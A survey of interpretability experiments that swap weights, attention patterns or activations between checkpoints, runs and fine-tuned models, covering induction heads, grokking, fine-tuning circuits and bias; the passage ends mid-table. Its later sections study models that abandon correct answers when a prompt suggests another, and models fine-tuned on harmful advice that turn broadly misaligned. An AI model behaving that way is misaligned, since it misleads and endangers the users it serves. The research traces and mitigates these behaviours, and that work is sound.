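Donors from different training times can also show when a part becomes useful for learning. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, did this with attention patterns. They trained an eight-layer model on invented biographies that give each person's birthplace, employer and four other facts. The model soon learned how common each answer was, then stopped improving for a long time before it began to learn facts about individuals.

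To find out what changed during this plateau, they saved checkpoints of the model and restarted training from the same initial weights. Each head in the new model used the attention pattern that the same head in one saved checkpoint produced on the same text. The new model learned everything else, but no gradients flowed back into the patterns.

The new model had no plateau when it used attention patterns from after the original model's plateau. Patterns from later checkpoints generally worked better, and most of the improvement occurred across checkpoints within the plateau. The attention needed to recall facts was therefore forming while performance stayed level. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to the error signal, which reaches mostly irrelevant tokens until the model attends to a person's name when it predicts a fact.

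Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the model attends mainly to the words that indicate the type of fact, such as "works for", and hardly to the name. This fits the explanation, though the evidence for that explanation is a correlation with attention measurements. The result also means that a part from an early checkpoint can hold a model back, so a series of donors should include an untrained model.

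Attention patterns suit this design because they contain only weights between positions, so differences in the residual stream's coordinates don't affect them. They also require no theory of the circuit, unlike the patterns Singh and colleagues set by hand. But Zucchet and colleagues replaced the patterns of all heads together, so the result doesn't show which heads mattered.

Two other studies pushed attention in small models toward a known ideal pattern and got similar results. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) started the push at different points in training and found that it shortened the plateau. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), a model that had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps learned its task in under 1,000 with the push.

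Weights from the same training family can also work, but only if they come from the right period of training. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) returned to the character task with fixed labels, so that the model could also memorize them. The model first learned to look up the label of the matching character. Later it switched to remembering which label belongs to a character and finding that label in the sequence.

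Transplanting the final layer 2 into frozen earlier checkpoints made little difference once the circuit had first formed. The two strategies therefore shared a second layer, and the switch between them took place in layer 1.

Further training showed that this sharing helps the lookup strategy form. On data that only the lookup strategy can solve, a new model stayed on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when layer 2 was fixed at its final weights from the earlier run. The researchers then took layer 2 from a run that could only use the memorizing strategy. Checkpoints from about 10 to 32 million training sequences let the lookup strategy form, but earlier and later ones didn't, presumably because the early ones had too little of the shared mechanism and the late ones had become too specialized. The effect would not have appeared if the researchers had tested only the final checkpoint of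 that run.

### What sets the timing

Knowing when induction heads will form helps in deciding where to save checkpoints. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a simple formula for the start of the rise in induction scores:

updates before the rise = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

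For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch, the formula gives about step 390. Xu found no head above the cutoff at step 512, but a head can begin to change well before it passes a cutoff. Step 256 is therefore a better checkpoint from which to resume training to study the beginning of the process. For Fittschen and colleagues' random model, the formula predicts about 39 million tokens, and the induction heads formed between roughly 21 and 42 million.

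Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23 percent but raises the number of tokens by 55 percent. One run can therefore be ahead of another when plotted by steps but behind it when plotted by tokens.

Studies disagree about whether longer sequences delay induction heads. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a minimal task, the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the sequence length. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and Lampinen, 2025) also found that they form faster with shorter sequences. In Aoyama and colleagues' language models, however, the rise came after fewer updates when sequences were longer. Their explanation is that longer sequences make the right token harder to find, but also give the model more tokens and more repeated word pairs per update.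 In ordinary text, the second effect seems to outweigh the first.

Induction heads form only if the training data make copying useful. Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token recurs within a sequence, and how often the same token follows it again. They fitted a boundary for when induction heads form. If 10 percent of tokens are recurrences, the same token must follow about 37 percent of the time, rising to about 89 percent if only 1 percent are recurrences. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) found that varied distances between the repeated tokens favor an induction head, while uniform distances favor a shortcut based on position.

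In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied individual training examples rather than statistics. They used only the gradients of an induction head's own weights to estimate how much training on each example would improve that head. They then retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters through the period when the heads form. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10 percent of the total, delayed the heads, and repeating those examples made the heads form earlier. Removing or repeating random examples had no such effect. Many of the influential examples were repetitive LaTeX, XML or code.

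The models ended with similar induction scores either way. The scores rose even when Chen and colleagues blocked learning from a random 95 percent of the examples. The influential examples therefore change how fast induction heads form, but no small set of them is essential.

Such a head start may sometimes last. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) began training with 1.2 billion tokens chosen for their effect on a circuit, and the model still did better on held-out text after 100 billion tokens. The advantage that Fittschen and colleagues found had vanished long before that point. But the chosen text may also have taught the model other useful things, so the lasting advantage may not come from the circuit.

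### What continued training adds, and what it costs

Singh and colleagues compared clamping with a test on frozen checkpoints. At each checkpoint of an ordinary run, they gave the model a perfect match and measured the loss, which then depends only on how well it copies. In this test, copying seemed to appear suddenly. But when they supplied the perfect match throughout training, the model's copying improved smoothly. The missing match had delayed copying in the ordinary run. The frozen test correctly showed that the model couldn't copy yet, but it couldn't identify this cause.

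Supplying a part changes every later weight update, so the experiment shows what training would do with the part in place, which may differ from how the original model developed. When Singh and colleagues fixed all eight layer-1 heads to attend to the previous token, learning became much slower, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. The difference between the modified run and the original can also grow or disappear with further training, so researchers need to measure it at several points.

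The same approach could test why copying comes before suppression in Pythia. Researchers could resume training from a checkpoint before the below-chance window and hold the copying heads' outputs at their averages. If the suppressing head then formed much later or not at all, that would be good evidence that copying helps it form. They would need to repeat the run with an equal number of unrelated heads held fixed, since any lasting disturbance might delay a head that forms late.

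## Grokking: exchanging weights between checkpoints and between runs

Grokking suits transplants between runs because researchers know the algorithm the networks learn, and each run learns a recognizably different version of it. The long delay between fitting the training examples and succeeding on unseen ones also leaves plenty of time to intervene.

### Modular addition as rotation

In addition modulo 7, 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and worked out how they solve it. The embedding places each number *n* on a circle at the angle *wn*, which it stores as a cosine and a sine. Here *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, where *p* is the modulus and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The attention and feed-forward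 blocks then add the two angles:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The output weights give each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

With *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, each unit is a turn of 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, one full turn plus 102.9, which is the position of 2. The scores are:

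| Answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Adding a second frequency widens the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With a modulus of 113, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998 at any single frequency, so the network needs several. Nanda and colleagues' main model used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

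A run with another seed would probably have used different frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) showed that this algorithm is a special case of one that works for any finite group, and that the choice of frequencies (or their equivalents in other groups) varies between seeds. After mixing weights from two runs, a researcher can therefore check which run's frequencies the hybrid ends up with.

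### The circuit grows before accuracy rises

Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay. Every update used all the training pairs, so one epoch is one step. They followed the circuit with two measures, both based on a Fourier transform of the logits over all pairs:

- Restricted loss keeps only the constant term and the terms for *a* + *b* at the five key frequencies. It measures how well the general circuit would do alone.
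- Excluded loss removes the key frequencies and keeps everything else. It measures, on the training pairs, how well the network would do without the general circuit.

Training then falls into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
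| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

On this account, the general circuit has formed well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumps. The jump comes when weight decay removes the memorized answers, which are no longer necessary.

The evidence for the algorithm comes from interventions on the trained model. Deleting any key frequency from its logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting nearly everything else lowered the loss by 70 percent. The model did worse than guessing when ten directions were removed from its feed-forward activations, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency.

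The evidence for the three phases comes mostly from tracking the model during training. Restricted and excluded loss delete frequencies only from logits that a checkpoint has already computed, and nothing is transplanted between checkpoints. The networks also failed to grok without weight decay or some other regularization. Removing regularization is an intervention on training, but it affects every weight, so it can't show what role the circuit itself plays.

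Restricted loss also has a weakness, because it could fall partly as a result of memorized answers. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) points out this problem for a similar filter that keeps all the frequencies for *a* + *b*. Applying that filter is the same as averaging the logits over all pairs with the same sum. With a modulus of 113, each sum has 113 pairs, and about 34 of them are in the training set, so a lookup table that knows only the training pairs and outputs zeros for the rest becomes perfect after filtering. Restricted loss keeps only five of the 56 frequencies, but a lookup table could still do well with those. The rise in excluded loss is better evidence, because deleting a few frequencies should hardly hurt a network that has only memorized.

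Other tasks show the same early progress. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) tracked the quality of the internal representation in several tasks and models. In every case, a substantial part of the improvement came before accuracy on unseen examples began to rise.

### Moving a learned embedding into a new network

If the useful structure forms early, moving it into a new network should shorten the delay. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a frozen embedding from a network that had grokked addition sped up grokking on related expressions such as 2*a* + *b*.

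Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, took the embedding from a smaller, weaker network trained on the same task. The two networks can have embeddings of different widths, so the new network's embedding is a product:

new embedding = A × B

A starts as the weak network's embedding, B starts as a random matrix of the right shape, and training then changes both.

An eight-layer transformer learned modular addition starting from the embedding of a small feed-forward network, taken when that network reached 30 percent accuracy on unseen pairs. The transformer generalized with little delay, and training both networks took about a fifth as long as training the transformer from scratch. A two-layer transformer with a transferred embedding reached 95 percent accuracy on unseen pairs 46 epochs after reaching it on the training pairs. With GrokFast, which speeds up grokking by amplifying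 part of the gradient, the gap was 1,119 epochs.

The product form alone could have helped, since it restricts the embedding. To see how much the donor's training mattered, Xu and colleagues took embeddings from eight points between epochs 100 and 2,000 of the weak network's training. The new network did better when its embedding came from a point where the weak network did better on unseen pairs, and only donors that had grokked gave nearly perfect accuracy with minimal delay. All eight donors had the same form, so the difference must come from what the embedding had learned. These results don't show whether the embedding would also help a frozen recipient.

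A large training set can also hide what a donor contributes. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers to halve even numbers and to triple odd ones and add 1, then froze the encoder (the half that reads the input) of a trained model and trained a new decoder on top. With 1,000 training numbers, the new decoder reached 96 percent accuracy, compared with 27 percent for one trained on a frozen random encoder. With 50,000 numbers, both encoders led to the same final accuracy, so a comparison of final accuracy using only the larger set would not have shown the trained encoder's advantage.

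### Exchanging norm and direction between runs

Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, mixed runs with different seeds without choosing a component at all. All the weights of a network form one long vector θ, which splits into two factors:

θ = *r* × *u*

The norm *r* is the vector's length, and *u* is its direction, a vector of length 1. Truong took checkpoints from before grokking in two runs, A and B, combined the norm of one with the direction of the other, and continued training. Truong calls these hybrids chimeras and asks which run's circuit and which run's delay a chimera ends up with.

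The networks were one-layer transformers that learned addition or multiplication modulo 59. Truong used ten pairs of runs for each task, and no seed appeared in more than one pair.

To identify a circuit, Truong measured how strongly each frequency appears in the token embedding. For multiplication, the numbers first have to be put in a different order, as successive powers of a suitable base, because multiplication modulo a prime is addition of exponents. Without this step, two artificial circuits with different frequencies had a similarity of 0.9998. With it, their similarity was 0. The score is

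lean = similarity to B's final circuit − similarity to A's final circuit

| Weights at the start of further training | Lean, addition | Lean, multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| A's direction, B's norm | −0.719 | −0.719 |
| A's direction, average of the two norms | −0.707 | −0.736 |
| B's direction, A's norm | +0.478 | +0.725 |
| Angle-matched random direction | −0.031 | −0.051 |

In all 40 recombinations in the first and third rows, the final circuit was closer to that of the run that supplied the direction.

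The last row is a control for the size of the change. A completely random direction would be a poor control because it is almost perpendicular to A's, while two networks trained on the same task are closer together. Truong therefore placed the random direction at the same angle φ from A's direction as B's. One way to construct such a direction is

*u* = cos φ × *u*_A + sin φ × *v*

where *v* is a random vector of length 1 perpendicular to *u*_A. These networks ended up about equally similar to A's circuit and B's, so turning the weights by that angle isn't enough to produce B's circuit.

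Combining B's direction with A's norm multiplies every weight in B's network by *r*_A/*r*_B, so none of A's learned structure is left. The reverse combination is A's network rescaled. The 40 out of 40 result is therefore less surprising than it seems. It shows that rescaling a half-trained network doesn't change which circuit it develops, but not that B's direction can take over a network that still contains A's. The exchange also works between seeds without any alignment of coordinates because all the weights in each hybrid come from one run and still fit together.

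Truong also exchanged the direction of one group of layers at a time, which does mix weights from two runs. For addition, exchanging the attention, feed-forward or unembedding weights alone moved the final circuit toward the donor's, with a lean of about 0.6 in each case. Exchanging all three together gave a lean of only 0.145, which Truong cannot explain. With three pairs per task, these results are only suggestive.

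### Interpolating between two directions

Truong's interpolation experiment is more informative because most of its hybrids contain both runs. It moves the direction gradually from A's to B's while keeping A's norm. The obvious way to mix two directions is a straight line, (1 − *t*)*u*_A + *t* *u*_B, where *t* runs from 0 to 1. But a straight line between two points on a sphere passes through the inside of the sphere, so the mixture is too short:

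length² = (1 − *t*)² + *t*² + 2*t*(1 − *t*) cos φ

If the directions are perpendicular, cos φ is 0. Halfway along, the squared length is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the length is 0.71, a loss of 29 percent. Any effect could then come from the smaller norm instead of the new direction. Spherical interpolation avoids this by following the surface of the sphere:

slerp(*u*_A, *u*_B, *t*) = [sin((1 − *t*)φ) / sin φ] *u*_A + [sin(*t*φ) / sin φ] *u*_B

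For perpendicular directions and *t* = 0.5, both factors are 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the length stays at 1.

The final circuit didn't change gradually with *t*. It stayed close to A's, then switched to B's over a narrow range. Truong first tested steps of 0.25 to find the interval that contained the switch, then halved that interval three times, which located the switch to within 1/64. The value of *t* at which it happened depended on the recipient, A:

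| Recipient | Switching point, addition | Switching point, multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| High norm | 0.238 to 0.297 | 0.235 to 0.443 |
| Low norm | 0.641 to 0.891 | 0.678 to 0.856 |

A high-norm network, which is still far from grokking, switches to the donor's circuit after a small turn toward the donor, while a low-norm network, which is close to grokking, keeps its own circuit until most of the turn is complete. High-norm networks still switched after a smaller turn when Truong continued training with the recipient's or the donor's optimizer state instead of a fresh one.

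Truong concludes that the recipient's norm predicts how easily another circuit can replace its own. That is true of these pairs, but the experiment doesn't show that the norm is the cause. Truong favored pairs with large differences in norm, so a high-norm recipient presumably had a low-norm donor, which was closer to grokking and may have had a more developed circuit. That circuit could explain the early switch equally well. Rescaling one recipient to several norms and finding the switching point for each would separate the two explanations.

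One of the two groups in each task also seems to have been small, with only two pairs for addition and three for multiplication. Truong gives the probability of such a clean separation by chance as 0.022 for addition and 0.0083 for multiplication. These are 1 in 45 and 1 in 120, the values for ten pairs split 2 and 8, and 3 and 7.

Truong also reads the circuit from the embedding alone, which is another limitation. A transplant that includes the donor's embedding directly changes what is measured, so some of the similarity to the donor may be present before any further training. A stronger test would also look for the frequencies in the neurons or the logits.

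It is unknown whether any of this holds in deeper networks, though grokking does occur in them. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer on modular arithmetic and patched attention heads between inputs at four checkpoints. At step 1,000, the heads that mattered were scattered over all layers. By step 100,000, they were in the first and last thirds of the network, and skipping the attention heads in the middle layers made almost no difference. A study of norm and direction in such a model could also vary which layers are exchanged, which isn't possible in a one-layer model.

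### Changing the norm once or holding it

When Truong gave a network another run's norm, the network's delay moved only about 30 percent of the way toward the other run's. The effect disappeared when Truong exchanged the norm of just one group of layers.

An earlier study with the same lead author suggests why the effect is so small. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, rescaled the weights of a small feed-forward network after every update to hold their norm at a chosen value. The time to grok grew exponentially with that value:

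time to grok ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

where ρ is the held norm divided by the norm at which the network groks when left alone. Holding the norm 10 percent higher therefore roughly doubles the time. But when they rescaled the weights only once, the network grokked within about 15 percent of its usual time, because training soon brought the norm back. A chimera also receives its new norm only once.

Rescaling the weights after every update might itself disturb training. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) tested this by continuing training from one saved state in four ways: without rescaling, or with the weight norm held at its current value, at 1.15 times that value, or at that value divided by 1.15. The grokking delay rose with the held norm in all twelve seeds. All three held runs were rescaled after every update, so the rescaling itself can't explain the differences between them.

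These results apply to networks where the norm determines the size of the outputs. Truong and colleagues found that layer normalization, which removes this dependence, changes the effect.

### Continuing from one saved state under different conditions

Copying a complete checkpoint and changing only how training continues avoids the mismatches of a transplant. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, did this 239,260 times across three tasks. They copied the weights, optimizer state, random-number state and data order, then briefly raised or lowered the weight decay before returning it to its original value.

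In one run, the network had to tell whether two numbers are both odd or both even. It fitted the training set by epoch 375 and generalized at around epoch 9,600. Changing weight decay before about epoch 5,000 shifted the time of grokking unpredictably. From about epoch 5,500, increasing it reliably made grokking happen sooner and decreasing it delayed grokking, even though accuracy on unseen examples was still at chance.

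Lin and Wang also mixed the weights of the changed and unchanged networks in varying proportions at the point where each generalized. After early changes, the mixtures had a high loss, which suggests that the two networks had reached different solutions. After late changes, the loss hardly rose. So late in the plateau, weight decay mainly affects when the network groks and no longer affects which solution it reaches. This fits with Truong's finding that recipients close to grokking keep their own circuits. In modular addition, though, the mixtures already had a low loss well before the effect on timing became orderly.

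The neurons that carry out the algorithm can change after grokking. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) copied a network that had grokked modular addition and continued training it with gradients rescaled to the same size for every neuron. The computation spread from the equivalent of about 154 of the layer's 256 neurons to about 254, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed above 98 percent. In a copy that continued training with the original update rule, the computation stayed concentrated. The number of neurons that a transplant has to move therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the task.

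### Swapping the readout across a single update

The closest thing in this literature to a transplant between checkpoints concerns the loss of a behavior. Janati and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on modular addition with Muon, a recent optimizer, for most of the weights. The networks grokked, but later their accuracy suddenly collapsed. In five runs, Janati and colleagues saved the checkpoints just before and just after the update that caused a collapse, then exchanged their readouts (the unembedding matrices). The table gives the accuracy on unseen pairs when the rest of the network comes from after the update:

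| Seed | Readout from before | Readout from after | Readout from before, plus a constant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4% | 31.9% | 32.1% |
| 1 | 94.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 100.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 91.0% | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 66.3% | 66.1% |

The old readout still worked with the new network, and the new readout sharply lowered the old network's accuracy, so the damage is in the readout. Readouts trained from scratch on collapsed networks recovered at least 98.2 percent accuracy, which means the rest of the network still contained the answers.

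The last column explains how one small update can do so much harm. If *h* is the final vector for an input, μ is the average of these vectors over the training pairs, and Δ*W* is the change in the readout, then the logits change by

Δ*W* *h* = Δ*W* (*h* − μ) + Δ*W* μ

The second term is the same for every input, so it favors some answers regardless of the question. By this point μ was over 10,000 long, so even a tiny Δ*W* produced a large shift. Adding only this shift to the old readout's logits reproduced each collapse almost exactly.

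Where the damage occurs depends on the architecture. Janati and colleagues also trained four networks with normalization, and these collapsed through updates to the embeddings instead.

In the networks without normalization, rounding errors in the gradient of the loss contributed to the harmful update, but finding that update didn't reveal them. When Janati and colleagues corrected these errors from step 6,000 onward, none of the five networks collapsed by step 100,000. When they used an accurate gradient only for the update that caused the collapse, all five still collapsed. By then the average vector had already grown very large, and the optimizer's running statistics reflected thousands of earlier steps.

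## Fine-tuning: finding which part of an existing circuit changed

Fine-tuning starts from a model whose circuits already work, so a behavior may improve because just one part of an existing circuit changed. To find which step of a circuit had improved, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced cross-model activation patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. The method copies activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model on the same prompt.

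### A circuit that tracks objects in boxes

The task is to remember which object is in each of seven boxes. A prompt begins "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", lists the other boxes, and ends "Box F contains the". The next word should be "apple". Llama-7B, an open language model from 2023, gets 66 percent right, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, not this task, get 82 percent. Random guessing among the seven objects would get 14 percent.

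To find the circuit in Llama, Prakash and colleagues used path patching, which replaces only the signal that one component sends to another. They started with the heads that affect the output directly and worked backward. After removing heads that contributed little, they had 72 in four groups, listed here in the order in which they act:

| Group | Heads | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
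| Structure readers | 5 | The queried box's label in the list | Collect information from that part of the list |
| Position detectors | 20 | The box's label in the question | Work out where in the list the object is |
| Position transmitters | 7 | Last token | Bring that position to the last token |
| Value fetchers | 40 | Last token | Attend to the object there and copy it |

A few heads belong to more than one group, because they act at more than one token.

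The model therefore finds the object by its place in the list. Patching between prompts supports this. If the position heads receive activations from a prompt whose answer is the third object, the model tends to name the third object in the list it was given. No such test revealed what the structure readers do, so their name is based only on where they attend.

The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models. They replaced the output of each of the remaining attention heads with its average and left the feed-forward blocks unchanged. The last column shows the same test with a larger circuit that they found separately in Goat-7B, one of the arithmetic models.

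| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Llama's 72 heads | Goat's 175 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 77% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 76% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through small added matrices | 82% | 73% | 81% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 79% |

Llama's circuit, without any adjustment, accounts for at least 88 percent of each tuned model's accuracy. Random sets of the same size scored close to zero. In the two arithmetic models, the circuit also does better than the whole of Llama.

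### Which groups carry the gain

For the grafts, Prakash and colleagues used the larger circuits of the arithmetic models, which have the same four groups. They recorded the outputs of one group in the tuned model and inserted them into Llama. Inserting the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama's accuracy to that of the tuned model. The position transmitters' outputs also improved it substantially, but the researchers report no gain from the other two groups.

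The value fetcher result is less informative than it looks, because these heads write the answer into the residual stream at the last token. Copying the outputs of dozens of them from a model that gets the answer right therefore mostly copies the answer. The graft would probably work just as well if only the earlier groups had improved.

The position transmitters are better evidence because Llama's own value fetchers still have to find and copy the object. They evidently do this better when they receive a clearer position, so part of the improvement is in the position signal, which the base model could already use. To test whether the value fetchers also improved, a researcher would have to transplant their weights into Llama and run them on Llama's own position signal.

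### Enhanced or extended?

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. But they also infer that it inserted additional components, because the circuits they found in the two arithmetic models have 175 heads each, compared with 72 in Llama's. Goat's circuit includes 54 of Llama's 72 heads, and the overlap is lowest among the value fetchers, at 27 of 40.

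The sizes aren't directly comparable, however, because path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to keep. The researchers started with the 90 highest-ranked heads in Llama and 200 in each arithmetic model, then pruned both sets in the same way. Some of the difference between 72 and 175 must come from these different starting numbers.

The 77 percent in the table also counts against the idea that the extra heads are new. With Llama's original weights, Goat's 175 heads do better than Llama's 72, so many of the extra heads must have been useful before any arithmetic training. The 175 heads also do better than the full Llama model. Averaging out the other heads closes 11 points of the 16-point gap between Llama and Goat without any fine-tuning.

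Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining heads push the output away from the correct object. In Goat, averaging out the same heads only lowers accuracy from 82 to 81 percent. Arithmetic training may have made these heads less harmful, in which case much of the gain would come from outside the circuit. Grafting these heads' outputs from Goat into Llama would test this.

There is good evidence that the tuned models use the same algorithm as Llama, at least for this one task, but much weaker evidence that fine-tuning improved one particular step of it.

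### Swapping attention between stages of post-training

A transplant between neighboring stages of post-training can narrow down when a circuit changed. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, October 2026) did this for biased answers. A model that knows the right answer to a multiple-choice question often switches to a wrong one when the prompt includes a cue, such as "I think the answer is B." The researchers measured how much a cue raises the probability of the wrong option.

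They first tested whether post-training had built the responsible heads. They copied the base model's query and output weights for six of these heads into a fine-tuned Tulu-3-8B, which then followed cues on 81 to 82 percent of prompts, compared with 80 percent before. Copying weights between the models can change this behavior, since copying the tuned model's first 12 layers into the base raised cue-following from 21 to 90 percent. The difference between the two models therefore isn't in the query and output weights of those six heads.

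A little ordinary training is enough to make the model use the heads. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on 200 general assistant examples that contained no cues, and it then followed cues in chat format at least as often as the fully tuned model. They took eight heads they had chosen in a different tuned model and replaced their outputs with the outputs from uncued prompts, which reversed 54 to 73 percent of the switched answers. Before this training, the base model could hardly answer questions in chat format, so some of the change may come from learning to answer them.

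Training for both Tulu and OLMo 2 ends with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, after training on preferences between responses. Cues had a stronger effect after this final stage in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out why, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the checkpoints before and after it, in the six layers just below the first head that attends mainly to the suggested option. The table shows how much of the gap each swap closed, first with the earlier patterns placed in the later checkpoint, then the reverse.

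| Layers swapped | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Six middle layers | 72%, 73% | 61%, 62% |
| Layer 17 | 68%, 64% | – |
| Six middle layers and layer 17 | 88%, 89% | – |
| Layers with heads that attend to the suggested option | −29%, −27% | 53%, 52% |

The specificity control failed at first. Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that the six middle layers must close more than twice as much of the gap as any set of control layers. But in Tulu, random sets that included layer 17, which contains the main head that writes the biased answer, closed 63 to 74 percent of the gap. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets of six layers for each model, excluding all layers with known circuit heads, and each set closed less than 30 percent.

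Excluding layer 17 from the controls is reasonable because it belongs to the circuit, but the researchers excluded it only after seeing the failure, and they tested the new sets on the same 57 Tulu questions. The result supports the claim that the change acts through the circuit's layers, but it doesn't show that the six middle layers are special in Tulu, where one other layer did nearly as well alone. The two effects also overlap, because they are 72 and 68 percent separately but only 88 percent combined. This would happen if the middle layers influence the answer partly by changing where layer 17 attends.

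Exchanging only the queries in the middle layers closed 46 to 57 percent of the gap, more than exchanging only the keys or only the values. The largest change was therefore in the queries, which specify what information attention retrieves. But queries depend on the residual stream as well as on the layer's own weights, so the weights responsible for the change could be in an earlier layer.

### The first ten steps of fine-tuning

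Both of these studies compare finished stages. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (October 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues came closest to measuring a time course. They fine-tuned three speech-recognition models on five Chinese dialects at three learning rates, and made transplants from each of the first ten training steps. They measured the character error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra characters.

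For each step, they built hybrids with the pretrained model's layers up to a certain depth and the fine-tuned layers above it. They also built the reverse, with fine-tuned layers below and pretrained layers above. They tried every depth, which came to about 5,500 hybrids.

At a learning rate of 0.0001, errors rose sharply in all three models within a few steps. Qwen3-ASR and FireRed-LLM soon recovered. In the first ten steps, recognition was worst at step 3 for Qwen3-ASR and at step 5 for FireRed-LLM, and hybrids made near these points often worked badly. The depth where the layers fitted together worst varied between models and steps, so the damage wasn't confined to one part of the network.

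By step 10, the hybrids generally made fewer errors, and the depth of the cut mattered less. Recovery apparently made the tuned layers compatible with the pretrained ones again. At a learning rate of 0.001, none of the models recovered fully, and no group of pretrained layers consistently restored recognition.

A bad score for a hybrid doesn't show which half caused it. The series also covers only 10 of the 391 steps in each run. It follows the damage and the start of recovery, but most of the dialect learning happens later. Applying the same design to later steps would show when the useful changes appear.

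After fine-tuning, the models recognized standard Mandarin less well. The early collapse seemed a likely cause, but this couldn't be tested with the hybrids. Wang and colleagues tested it by training another copy, which early on received scaled-down updates from the original run and then gradually switched to its own updates. At a learning rate of 0.0001, this copy avoided the severe collapse, but its recognition of standard Mandarin still got worse later, so the collapse is not necessary for the forgetting.

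### Heads shared by misaligned models

Emergent misalignment is harmful behavior on unrelated topics in a model fine-tuned only on narrow harmful examples, such as bad medical advice. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested whether fine-tuning on different narrow datasets changes the same attention heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

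In each model, they estimated the direction in layer 23 that separates misaligned responses from aligned ones. They then grafted one head at a time from the tuned model into the base and measured how far each graft moved the base toward that direction. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, ranked in the top five of 368 in all three models. Random rankings would put an average of about 0.001 heads in all three top fives.

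The three models aren't independent, though, because they share a base model and a training setup, and the responses that defined the directions all came from the medical model. The agreement shows that this base model tends to become misaligned through the same heads, but a different base model might do so through others.

To see whether the heads matter, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the base model's outputs while it wrote answers:

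| Misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Base outputs in the top five heads | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Base outputs in five random heads of the same layers | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, but the difference from the random heads was clear in all three models.

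The transfer test moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one tuned model to another and measured each model's preference for a fixed misaligned response over an aligned one. A value of 100 percent means the donor's heads have the same effect on this preference as the recipient's own, relative to the base model's heads.

| Donor | Into medical | Into finance | Into sports |
|---|---|---|---|
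| Medical | 100% | 59% | 83% |
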